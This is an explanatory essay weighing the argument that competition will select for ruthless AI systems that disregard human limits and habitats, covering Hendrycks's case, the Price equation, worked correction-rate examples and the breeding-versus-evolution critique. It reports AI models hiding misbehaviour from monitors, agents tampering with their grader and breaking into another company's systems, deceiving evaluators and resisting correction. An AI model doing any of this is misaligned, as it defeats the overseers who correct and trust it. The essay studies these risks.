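# The argument that market and military competition will produce ruthless AI systems indifferent to human habitats

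## What the argument claims and where it came from

The newest artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies compete to sell such systems, and armed forces compete to field them. Some researchers argue that this competition will eventually fill the world with AI systems that disregard human beings, even if nobody sets out to build one. Their reasoning comes from the idea of selection in evolutionary biology. Some variants in a population persist and multiply more than others, so their traits spread. If companies and armies keep copying whichever systems win, the traits that help systems win will become common, whether or not people like them. One of those traits may be a readiness to ignore any limit that gets in the way. Powerful systems with that trait could treat the land, water and energy people depend on much as people have treated the forests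 and wetlands of other species.

### The five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems vary, and people copy them. Developers train many versions, customers adapt those versions to their own purposes, and rivals imitate the ones that do well, so that each generation resembles the last without being identical to it.
2. Competition decides which versions spread. The fitness of an AI system, in the sense that matters here, is how fast it spreads: how widely people adopt, copy or imitate it.
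3. Ruthless systems win. A side constraint is a limit on how a system may pursue its goal, such as "do not break the law". A ruthless system drops a side constraint whenever dropping it helps the system reach its goal, and this is supposed to give it an edge over a system that keeps to its limits.
4. Humans lose the power to correct these systems. As AI takes over more work and more decisions, people can no longer switch it off, retrain it or do without it.
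5. Indifferent systems use up what humans need. The human habitat (land, food, water, breathable air, energy and a tolerable climate) goes to other uses.

The argument's end point is displacement, which can mean that people lose their roles, their control over institutions or their living conditions. Extinction is the extreme case. The milder forms could occur at step 4, but only the last step threatens human life itself.

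A reader may find every step plausible and still have reason to doubt the whole argument. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33% (0.8^5). Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the example shows why it is worth examining the steps one at a time.

Some of the argument's premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is easy to see. These are that AI systems vary, that people copy them and that competition selects among them. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that families of models replicate through deployment and distillation (the training of one model on the outputs of another), vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. This does not establish how strong the selection is or how far people steer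 it.

The claim that ruthless systems win is also empirical, but the evidence so far covers only part of it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. They also cite a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of these agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases show systems dropping limits to score well, but not that such systems spread faster than better-behaved ones. A system that breaks into another company's computers may be a serious liability to its owner.

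The loss of control and the loss of habitat, by contrast, would require future AI systems that can keep themselves running and replicate without human help. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model shows how much depends on this condition. Each AI instance in the model either does something useful for humans, which reduces its own replication, or spends everything on replication. Selection can favour a mixture of the two behaviours if humans restore helpful instances first after a failure. Instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can bring down many of them at once, and humans then have some influence over which ones come back. Helpfulness therefore works as insurance against such failures. Without this effect, selection would be expected to eliminate the helpful instances, because all AI lineages benefit equally from a thriving human population, including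 those that contributed nothing.

Helping humans is worthwhile insurance for an AI lineage only if humans can tell helpful instances from the rest and the lineage needs human help to recover. If human judgement falls below a certain accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness. The same happens, even if humans judge perfectly, once the lineages' capacity to restore themselves is large enough relative to what humans can offer. Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, however, AI declines as the human population shrinks, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. These results depend on the assumptions of a simplified model, but they suggest that the most extreme form of the fifth step requires AI systems that no longer need people, as well as ruthlessness.

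### Indifference, malice and ruthlessness

None of the five steps mentions hatred. Indifference means giving human welfare no weight of its own, not wishing humans harm, and many animals do damage without ill will. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. A lioness is readier to mate after losing young cubs, so the killer has offspring of his own sooner, and a gene for kindness towards all cubs would become rarer. By one estimate, infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, gets into an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a passing cow is likely to eat them both. Biologists call such behaviour selfish because it spreads the animal's own genes at the expense of others. The word implies nothing about motive, either in biology or when writers on AI borrow it.

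The definition includes "of its own" because an indifferent system may treat people very well for as long as it needs them, as a farmer looks after a tractor. Good treatment today is therefore weak evidence of concern. Indifference is also different from ruthlessness. An indifferent system that never breaks its side constraints could be quite safe if the constraints were good, while a system devoted to one person's welfare might be ruthless towards everybody else. The danger in the argument's conclusion comes from systems that are both indifferent and ruthless.

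Readers can also confuse ruthless developers with ruthless systems. A ruthless developer is a person or company that knowingly risks other people's safety for money or victory. Such a developer might still sell a scrupulous product because customers insist on one. A conscientious developer might unknowingly release a ruthless system after choosing the version with the best results, with no way to see how it got them. The agents that attacked their own grader at OpenAI are an example of this difference, since the company wanted a measurement and tampering with the grader spoils the measurement. If the selection argument is right, replacing greedy executives with decent ones would not be enough to prevent ruthless systems, so long as the decent ones still had to choose systems by their results.

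### How it differs from instrumental convergence

An older argument for expecting trouble from AI rests on instrumental convergence, the observation that most goals call for the same means. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will achieve nothing more once someone switches it off. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, lists self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency as drives that rational systems share. A press release about the paper, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, quotes his example of a robot built to win at chess. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop the nervous onlookers who have been told they can always unplug it, even though it has no interest in them.

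That reasoning doesn't depend on competition and would apply even to a single machine that was never copied. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues along these lines that AI that surpasses humans will very likely pursue goals, that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. The selection argument is a prediction about which goals and limits will survive many rounds of copying, rather than an analysis of what a given goal implies. If the danger comes from the goal, a developer who finds a safe one has solved the problem, at least for that system. Under selection, the safe system may still lose to a less careful rival, and its safety would be lost with it.

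The two arguments can support each other, since systems that protect themselves and gather resources are likely to last. They can also conflict. A commenter on *Intelligence or evolution*, an AI Alignment Forum post that compares the two as sources of risk, objects that superintelligent systems would not evolve in Darwin's sense. They would preserve their ultimate goals, and the first one strong enough would stop anybody from creating rivals, so selection would end for lack of variation and competitors. This is a fair point about what happens once a system has that much power, but it doesn't address the period before then, when people do the copying. The goals that the last system locks in would be whichever ones had survived that period.

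### From Samuel Butler to Geoffrey Hinton

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed an early version of the idea in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". His account included variation, copying, selection and the loss of human supremacy, but not ruthlessness. He thought machines would be free of avarice and jealousy. They would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, kindly on the whole, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

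Butler himself saw that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, and that it was in humans' interest to help them do so. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it. Lo and Zhao open their paper with a quotation from his letter and try to answer whether dependence would keep machines kind. They also trace the modern worry to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who described early artificial life-forms as dependent on humans for their reproduction, foresaw that this could change, and urged people to shape their evolution early.

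Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, introduced the two kinds of competition that the argument now concerns. His 2013 paper opens by claiming that "military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems", and the 2014 journal version keeps those words. The abstract adds that such systems are likely to behave in harmful and anti-social ways unless people design them very carefully. A companion post, *Autonomous systems are imminent* (Omohundro 2013), explains the pressure. Where speed decides the outcome, as in high-frequency trading or missile defence, a human in the loop is a handicap. A program that runs a business without human help is also easy to copy, so a profitable one will soon have many duplicates. This is close to a selection argument, but in Omohundro's account competition hurries people into building autonomous systems, and the harm comes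 from the drives that rational systems share.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how automated companies could crowd people out without any single system taking over, and in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, put the argument in fully Darwinian terms. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They agree that the danger could be grave, but only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. One of the paper's epigraphs comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected that if people programmed AI systems badly, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. In 2026 a debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) took up the same disagreement, over whether people breed AI systems or the systems evolve on their own.

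The best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of AI. In 2023, as MIT Sloan reported, he thought a halt to AI development unlikely because nobody in a capitalist system can stop Google from competing with Microsoft. A year later he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the AI systems themselves could compete. If one of two chatbots is a little more self-interested than the other, he said, it will grab more data centres because they make it smarter, and from then on "the most competitive one wins".

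By late May 2026, Hinton was again emphasizing the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in New York in which Hinton traced human tribalism to ages of competition between warring bands and compared this with the race to build the most capable AI. He thought the race would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". In his view, someone with stock options would build a huge computer and get on with it, while someone who cared about the future of humanity would try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings. This claim about what developers neglect under pressure supports the selection argument only if kinder AI systems also lose out when AI systems compete, as the chatbot example assumes.

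Hinton's authority should not settle the matter, and neither should his estimates, since none of them separates competition from other causes. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. MIRI quotes him at 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, at more than 50% for "the existential threat".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to the talk on other grounds. He replied that language models are interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings, and are not beings themselves. Lichtenberg comments that if Hinton is wrong to call them beings, much of the urgency disappears. That may be true of Hinton's framing, but the selection argument requires only behaviour that spreads, just as a liver fluke makes an ant climb grass whether or not the fluke experiences anything.

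## How selection could favour ruthless systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for the first three steps. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and wrote the paper for a wider audience than the AI researchers he usually addresses. He argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, he concludes, the most influential AI systems will be selfish. Some developers may succeed in building altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones, and Hendrycks expects the less altruistic systems to win.

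He uses "selfish" as biologists do, but with a system's information, such as its code, in place of genes. A program that automates a job and puts people out of work counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, notes that such a program may not be aware of what a human is. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a world where software took over people's jobs and obeyed every law would be full of selfish AI. The later steps of the argument depend on the narrower claim that ruthless systems will spread faster than constrained ones.

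### The three conditions

Natural selection does not require genes. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which it occurs, and they apply to any population of things that vary and persist:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

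Hendrycks finds these Lewontin conditions in languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. His most detailed example is the web browser. Google's Chrome added features that users liked, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with many websites. People switched, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread and Internet Explorer's died out, even though browsers don't reproduce as organisms do.

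Hendrycks then argues that AI meets each condition. On variation, he expects many AI systems rather than a single one that becomes all-powerful overnight. Armies and companies want different things, individuals will adapt a general model to their own needs, and several systems can work in parallel. Groups of different models also tend to be more accurate than any one model, and a single fault is less likely to wipe out a varied population, just as a field planted with several strains is safer from disease. He thinks AI systems might at first keep humans around for the sake of variety, but he compares this to adding toddlers to a jury, which does not improve its verdicts.

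Retention is the easiest condition to meet. Developers copy a model exactly, adjust it, or train a new one from scratch with the datasets and architectures that worked last time. Rivals also imitate its behaviour. Rapid change doesn't prevent retention, because each version only needs to resemble the one before it. Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes, whereas human generations take decades.

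AI systems differ in fitness because some win more users than others. Hendrycks lists four traits that could help a system spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence and resources. Customers look for usefulness. The mere appearance of usefulness can develop when people reward a system for answers they believe are right, since a system that knows more than its judges may do better by telling them what they expect to hear. A system can be hard to switch off without any cunning. If one program is easy to remove and another is built into a company's daily operations, the company will probably still be running the second one in ten years.

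Because AI meets all three conditions, Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be more intense when systems adapt faster and vary more, and when their makers compete harder. He thinks this makes the argument more secure than older ones, which rely on some flaw in training to produce a dangerous system.

The inference is too quick because the three conditions establish that a population will evolve, but not in which direction. Car designs meet them too, and Hendrycks himself observes that regulations influence which cars spread. His appendix contains a stricter version, taken from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Natural selection will change a trait if individuals vary in it, if it helps to cause differences in how much information they leave behind, and if the variation carries over "without developmental bias",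 meaning without a systematic push in one direction between parent and offspring. To apply this to ruthlessness, one would have to show that ruthless systems spread faster because they are ruthless, and that developers do not keep making each successor less ruthless.

### Why a system with fewer limits might win

Hendrycks argues that ruthless systems have an advantage because they have more choices. He imagines companies giving AI agents their own goals, such as designing the next car model, along with side constraints like "don't break the law" and "don't lie". A less responsible company replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it also has "more options". It may seldom use them, but it does better than its rival whenever an undetected crime would help. People judge both agents by their results, so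 they copy the one that cheats.

Hendrycks tells a story, which he presents as speculation and not a forecast, in which people gradually supervise AI agents less. An agent that has run successful advertising campaigns for a year without needing correction gets vaguer instructions and fewer checks. Later it gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks thinks companies that refuse to give agents such powers will lose to companies that do.

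The point about options is weaker for an agent that can misjudge its chances, because an extra option is only sure to be harmless if the agent always chooses the best one. Suppose a crime earns a company $1 million and costs it $20 million if anyone finds out. The crime pays only if the risk of discovery is below 5%. An agent that puts the risk at 2% when it is really 10% will lose the company $1 million on average each time it goes ahead, so a flat prohibition would have been more profitable.

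Other people may also respond to what an agent is willing to do, not only to what it has done. A customer with secrets to protect has good reason to avoid a supplier whose software keeps promises only when someone is watching. For that customer, the side constraint is part of what makes the product worth buying. Hendrycks can reply that the agent will hide its willingness to cheat along with the cheating. That may be right, but the ruthless system's advantage then depends on how well outsiders can tell it from a constrained one, which will differ between industries.

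Hendrycks's historical evidence concerns how well developers understand their systems, which is a different kind of safety from side constraints. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with explicit rules that its makers could read and explain. Two decades later AlphaZero taught itself chess and would easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired skills that nobody had planned. At each stage developers gave up some understanding in return for better performance, and Hendrycks is right that competition encouraged them to do so. But Deep Blue had no side constraints and did not need any, whereas ChatGPT's developers tried to make it refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. That limit was weak, and Hendrycks mentions that users soon talked ChatGPT into answering, but its presence shows that a more capable system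 does not always have fewer side constraints than the one before.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation as the formal basis of his three conditions. George Price derived it in London while reworking the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of altruism between relatives. The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next, and nothing in it refers to genes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for separate generations. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

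ΔZ = Cov(fᵢ/F, zᵢ) + Σ yᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

For AI, a generation can be one round in which developers release systems, customers adopt some of them, and developers produce the next versions. The symbols then have these meanings:

- i numbers the kinds of system in the population, and xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to kind i at the start of the round.
- zᵢ is the amount of the trait that kind i has. For ruthlessness, let it be 1 if the system is ruthless and 0 if it isn't.
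- Z is the average of zᵢ over the population, which here is simply the ruthless share. ΔZ is the change in Z over one round.
- fᵢ is the fitness of kind i: how many copies there are after the round for each copy before it. F is the average fitness of the whole population.
- Cov is the covariance, Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/F − 1)(zᵢ − Z). It is positive if systems with more of the trait spread faster than average, negative if they spread more slowly, and zero if the two are unrelated.
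- yᵢ equals xᵢfᵢ/F, the share that kind i's successors make up once the copying is over.
- zᵢ′ is the average amount of the trait among those successors.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the kinds.

The first term, differential adoption, is positive if companies, armies and other users copy ruthless systems more than constrained ones. The second term, change between versions, covers anything that makes a successor differ from its predecessor. This includes human correction, as when a developer finds that a system cheats and retrains it, so that its successor has a lower value of z. The second term can also be positive, if training for better results makes constrained systems ruthless or if customers remove the limits from the systems they buy. It then adds to any positive effect of the first.

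In biology, the second term usually consists of small, random mutations, most of which are slightly harmful. AI developers make large changes on purpose, and Harris expects that if AI systems design their own successors, even the first generation may have little in common with them. A theory of AI evolution therefore cannot treat the second term as a minor adjustment to the first.

The equation is true by arithmetic for any population, so it cannot show whether ruthless systems spread faster, or by how much. A critic of Hendrycks could use it to describe a world in which ruthlessness dies out. The equation also cannot predict more than one round ahead unless somebody adds a rule for how fitness and traits will change.

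### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that unconstrained (ruthless) systems start as 1% of the population and spread 5% faster per round than constrained systems. Suppose also that every successor is of the same kind as its predecessor, so the second term of the Price equation is zero. The ratio of unconstrained to constrained systems then starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% each round. Unconstrained systems make up half the population after about 94 rounds and 99% after about 188.

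The change is hard to notice at first. The first round raises the ruthless systems' share by only 0.05 of a percentage point, and after 30 rounds they still make up only about 4% of all systems. When their share is near 50%, it rises by about 1.2 percentage points a round. A regulator who waited for clear evidence of a trend might well start acting when the change was fastest.

Now suppose developers convert a share m of the unconstrained systems back to constrained ones after each round of copying. If s is the advantage in spreading (here 0.05) and p is the unconstrained share at the start of a round, the share at the end is (1 − m)(1 + s)p/(1 + sp). The unconstrained share stops changing when it reaches 1 − m(1 + s)/s. The long-run results are as follows.

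| Share of unconstrained systems converted each round (m) | Unconstrained share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 4% | 16% |
| 4.8% or more | 0% |

At a correction rate of 2%, for example, the share of unconstrained systems settles at 58%, where adoption adds about 1.2 points each round and correction removes the same amount. These systems disappear once the correction rate m reaches s/(1 + s), which is about 4.8% in this case. The threshold is about 1% for an advantage of 1%, and almost 17% for an advantage of 20%.

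Developers could also remove the unconstrained systems instead of converting them. The threshold is the same, because either way the unconstrained systems' share shrinks when (1 − m)(1 + s) is less than 1. Below the threshold, removal is much less effective than conversion, because each converted system adds to the number of constrained ones. Removing 2% of the unconstrained systems a round only delays the takeover. They reach half the population after about 161 rounds, instead of 94 without removal, and their share keeps rising towards 100%.

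Even if ruthless systems have an advantage, whether they take over depends on its size relative to the rate of correction, and Hendrycks specifies neither in his verbal argument. If customers avoid ruthless systems, or if the penalties exceed the gains from ruthlessness, the advantage is negative and these systems disappear even without correction.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained of this gap shortly after the paper came out, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He asked for a proper model, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. He wanted it to reflect that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he thought few of us set out to hire ruthless employees. He also wanted it to include the contracts economists study between an employer and an agent, in which the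 agent's reward depends on the results. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, and could not see how the paper supported so high a figure. The example above supports his doubt, since a modest change in either rate can turn a takeover into an extinction of the ruthless systems. The contracts are less reassuring than people's preferences, because rewarding an agent for results means rewarding results that look good, and a ruthless system that doesn't get caught can produce those too.

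Hendrycks's answer to the argument about correction is that developers who correct their systems are also competing. If a correction makes a system less effective, its developer is at a disadvantage, and somebody else may go on selling the uncorrected version. He sees most of developers' choices as responses to competition, so he does not separate human choice from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, instead treat human choice as domestication. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats their doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish traits.

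The example supports Hendrycks on one point. It assumes that every unconstrained system is equally likely to be corrected. If one group of developers never corrects anything, their ruthless systems keep the full 5% advantage and eventually take over the whole population, however careful other developers are and even if the average correction rate is above the threshold.

Concealment can also lower the correction rate. Suppose auditors inspect 10% of all systems each round and recognise 60% of the ruthless ones they inspect. They then correct 6% of the ruthless systems each round, which is enough to eliminate them. If the systems get better at passing inspections and the auditors recognise only 20%, the correction rate falls to 2% and the ruthless share rises to 58%. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that cut their emissions only during official tests.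 In the experiment cited by Lo and Zhao, reasoning models learned to hide their misbehaviour, which suggests that concealment can also arise in AI without a dishonest manufacturer.

Harris arrives at a similar worry through a mathematical model in which people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive but do not control what those descendants are like. He proves that fitness need not rise over time and may even fall to zero, so evolution does not always improve whatever it selects for. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, so one that prospers now but designs poor successors will eventually lose out. By the same reasoning, a ruthless system could win many customers and still have its line fail if its successors kept getting shut down.

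Harris finds conditions under which fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. Under these conditions, if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness a program gets from its real ability, evolution selects for both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but it might not prevent ruthlessness in general. A test score is an objective criterion, and the OpenAI agents tampered with their grader to get a better one. Harris's model also leaves out AI systems communicating with each other or adjusting to human behaviour, so it probably understates the opportunities for deception.

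### Whether natural altruism would extend to people

Selection does not always produce selfish behaviour. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's young. Hendrycks responds to this objection by examining the mechanisms that sustain such behaviour. He argues that each would fail between AI and humans, or even make matters worse.

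Hendrycks begins with reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another because the two will meet again and the favour may be returned. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a good reputation, which brings help from third parties. Both can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish individual, but only if the other side has something to give. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from helping them, much as people cooperate often with one another but hardly ever with ravens. AI systems might well exchange favours among themselves and leave humans out. A set of slides named after the paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), extends the reasoning to commerce, which would also lose its appeal to AI systems as they advanced.

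Reciprocity does not require the two sides to be equals, however. Flowering plants and their pollinators cooperate despite an enormous gap in abilities, because each provides something the other cannot easily get elsewhere. Reciprocity between people and AI systems would depend on whether the systems still need anything from people, such as electricity, repairs or legal permission to operate, which superior intelligence alone would not supply. Lo and Zhao's model depends on the same question. Hendrycks is probably right about a world in which people have nothing left to offer. Until then, reciprocity could favour systems that keep their side constraints, and he does not estimate how long that period would last.

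Hendrycks next considers kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule, as *Evolution of Cooperation* gives it, is that selection favours such help when r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, c the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient. The benefit must be more than twice the cost when r is one half, and more than a thousand times the cost when r is one thousandth. Hendrycks reverses the rule, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than the relatedness, which would make strangers the most likely beneficiaries. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because humans and AI systems have almost no relatedness in the sense he intends, and the correct rule predicts almost no altruism between them. He remarks that we are much more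 closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

He adds that kin selection could work against humans. If exact copies of a model count as related with r equal to 1, Hamilton's rule favours any help between them that brings more benefit than it costs, so they could become very loyal to one another and not at all to us. This is a reasonable fear about large numbers of identical agents, but copies of a scrupulous model would support one another just as readily as copies of a ruthless one. Kinship could therefore strengthen whichever lineage is already common without making ruthlessness more likely to win. Hamilton's rule also concerns help that leaves the helper worse off on balance. A system that spreads because it serves people well benefits from helping them, so it doesn't need to be related to them.

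In group selection, a trait spreads because groups whose members have it defeat other groups, even if it burdens the individual. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would beat most other tribes. Hendrycks doubts that group selection would protect people, because a group made up only of AI systems would outdo a mixed group of AI systems and humans once the humans stopped contributing. Group selection also tends to make individuals kind to insiders and vicious to outsiders. As an example, he cites chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and attack others without mercy.

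The groups now competing to use AI are companies and armed forces, all of which contain people. A company whose AI agent deceives its managers is at a disadvantage against one whose agent tells them the truth. As long as the competing groups include both people and AI, group selection should favour systems that are loyal to the people they work for. But this loyalty need not protect outsiders. An agent that serves its company faithfully and cheats everyone else fits Hendrycks's prediction quite well, and so would a weapon that is loyal to the armed force using it.

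Finally, more intelligent systems might reason their way to better morals, as humans have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to strangers. Hendrycks replies that this could protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AI systems act on them, and systems that know them will choose to follow them. He is most persuasive on the second condition. A utilitarian system, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might decide that people take up too much space and energy and replace them with happier machines. A system that followed Kant might refrain from killing us or lying to us but take no interest in whether our lives went well. Even a social contract like John Rawls's, in which nobody knows what position they will hold in society, might exclude humans, just as human contracts exclude cows.

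These are good reasons not to rely on machine morality, but they do not show that selection would remove it. The utilitarian system that replaces humanity does so because of its moral theory, not because of competition, and it is not selfish in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks also demands more of a system than is necessary. Developers can train a dependable limit against killing into a system that has not discovered that killing is wrong. Whether that limit survives again depends on how much it reduces the system's fitness and how often developers restore it.

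Hendrycks's list of mechanisms is also incomplete. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes five that the biologist Martin Nowak identified, and Hendrycks does not discuss one of them, network reciprocity, in which individuals deal mainly with their neighbours and clusters of cooperators do better than the defectors around them. Constrained AI systems might compete successfully in a similar way if they and their users dealt mostly with one another, but only if they could keep ruthless systems out.

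*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of mothers that suckle other females' calves, uses a different classification, which includes enforcement and by-product mutualism. Enforcement is close to the remedies in which Hendrycks has more confidence, such as incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain exploiters. In by-product mutualism, an individual benefits others by doing what is good for itself. This probably best describes how most commercial AI systems treat their users today. A company copies an assistant because people like it and pay for it, so the assistant spreads by being helpful, even if it is indifferent to its users. This can last as long as people decide what to copy and can tell real help from an imitation of it.

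## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

Boudry and Friederich raise the main objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, using dogs as an example. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others, so dogs meet all three Lewontin conditions. Yet selection has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. If people decide which dogs breed, the fittest dogs are the ones people like best, so survival of the fittest need not favour selfishness.

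Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. To show that AI evolves, he needs only the Lewontin conditions, which breeding also satisfies. To show that AI will become selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses the parents. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the mechanism is the same in both cases, but point out that the traits it produces depend on who or what does the selecting.

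### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He compares populations along several dimensions, and a typical case of natural selection scores high on most of them. Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear divide between generations. Empires are also marginal because they grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any definite sense. Boudry and Friederich place AI development towards the marginal end.

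| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Uncertain: copying errors or deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Transmission | From a few parents to their offspring | Also sideways, between unrelated systems |
| Direction of variation | Blind | Engineers partly foresee what a change will do |
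| Direction of selection | Blind | People choose the traits they want |

Sideways transmission makes AI less Darwinian because systems acquire traits from rival lineages as well as from their own predecessors. If every developer adopts a rival's improvement, the lineage that had it first gains no lasting lead. But this doesn't make harmful traits spread more slowly. A method of cheating that improves results could pass from one developer to another within months, without one lineage having to displace the others.

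Godfrey-Smith's framework has other dimensions that Boudry and Friederich do not apply to AI. One is reproductive specialisation, such as the division in animals between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. AI development arguably scores high on this dimension, since new versions usually descend from a developer's master copy, while the copies that serve customers leave no successors. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own features. An assistant preinstalled on every phone could spread widely without being better than its rivals, and this kind of luck weakens selection for all traits, including ruthlessness.

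Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to who or what directs selection. Even if all variation were random, an intelligent selector could keep only the obedient variants. This is the strongest part of their case, and it doesn't depend on AI being a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in every other respect.

### What domestication guarantees

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems fully domesticated so far. OpenAI decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Developers can also be expected to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

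People can breed things they do not understand. For most of history, they bred plants and animals without knowing anything about genes, and sometimes the results were bad, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be returning engineering to this more primitive state. They also concede that regulators will find it harder to anticipate every failure with AI than with aircraft, because AI has so many uses. Aircraft became much safer even though airlines compete. They argue that neither difficulty makes the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

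An intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with selfish aims to hide is already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers responding effectively. This is a good answer to the claim that deception starts the process, but a system can conceal its behaviour without having selfish aims. The reasoning models that hid their misbehaviour needed only the goal of earning a better score, and this kind of concealment makes it just as hard for designers to correct a system.

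### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more worried account of evolvable AI in PNAS in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever survives there spreads.

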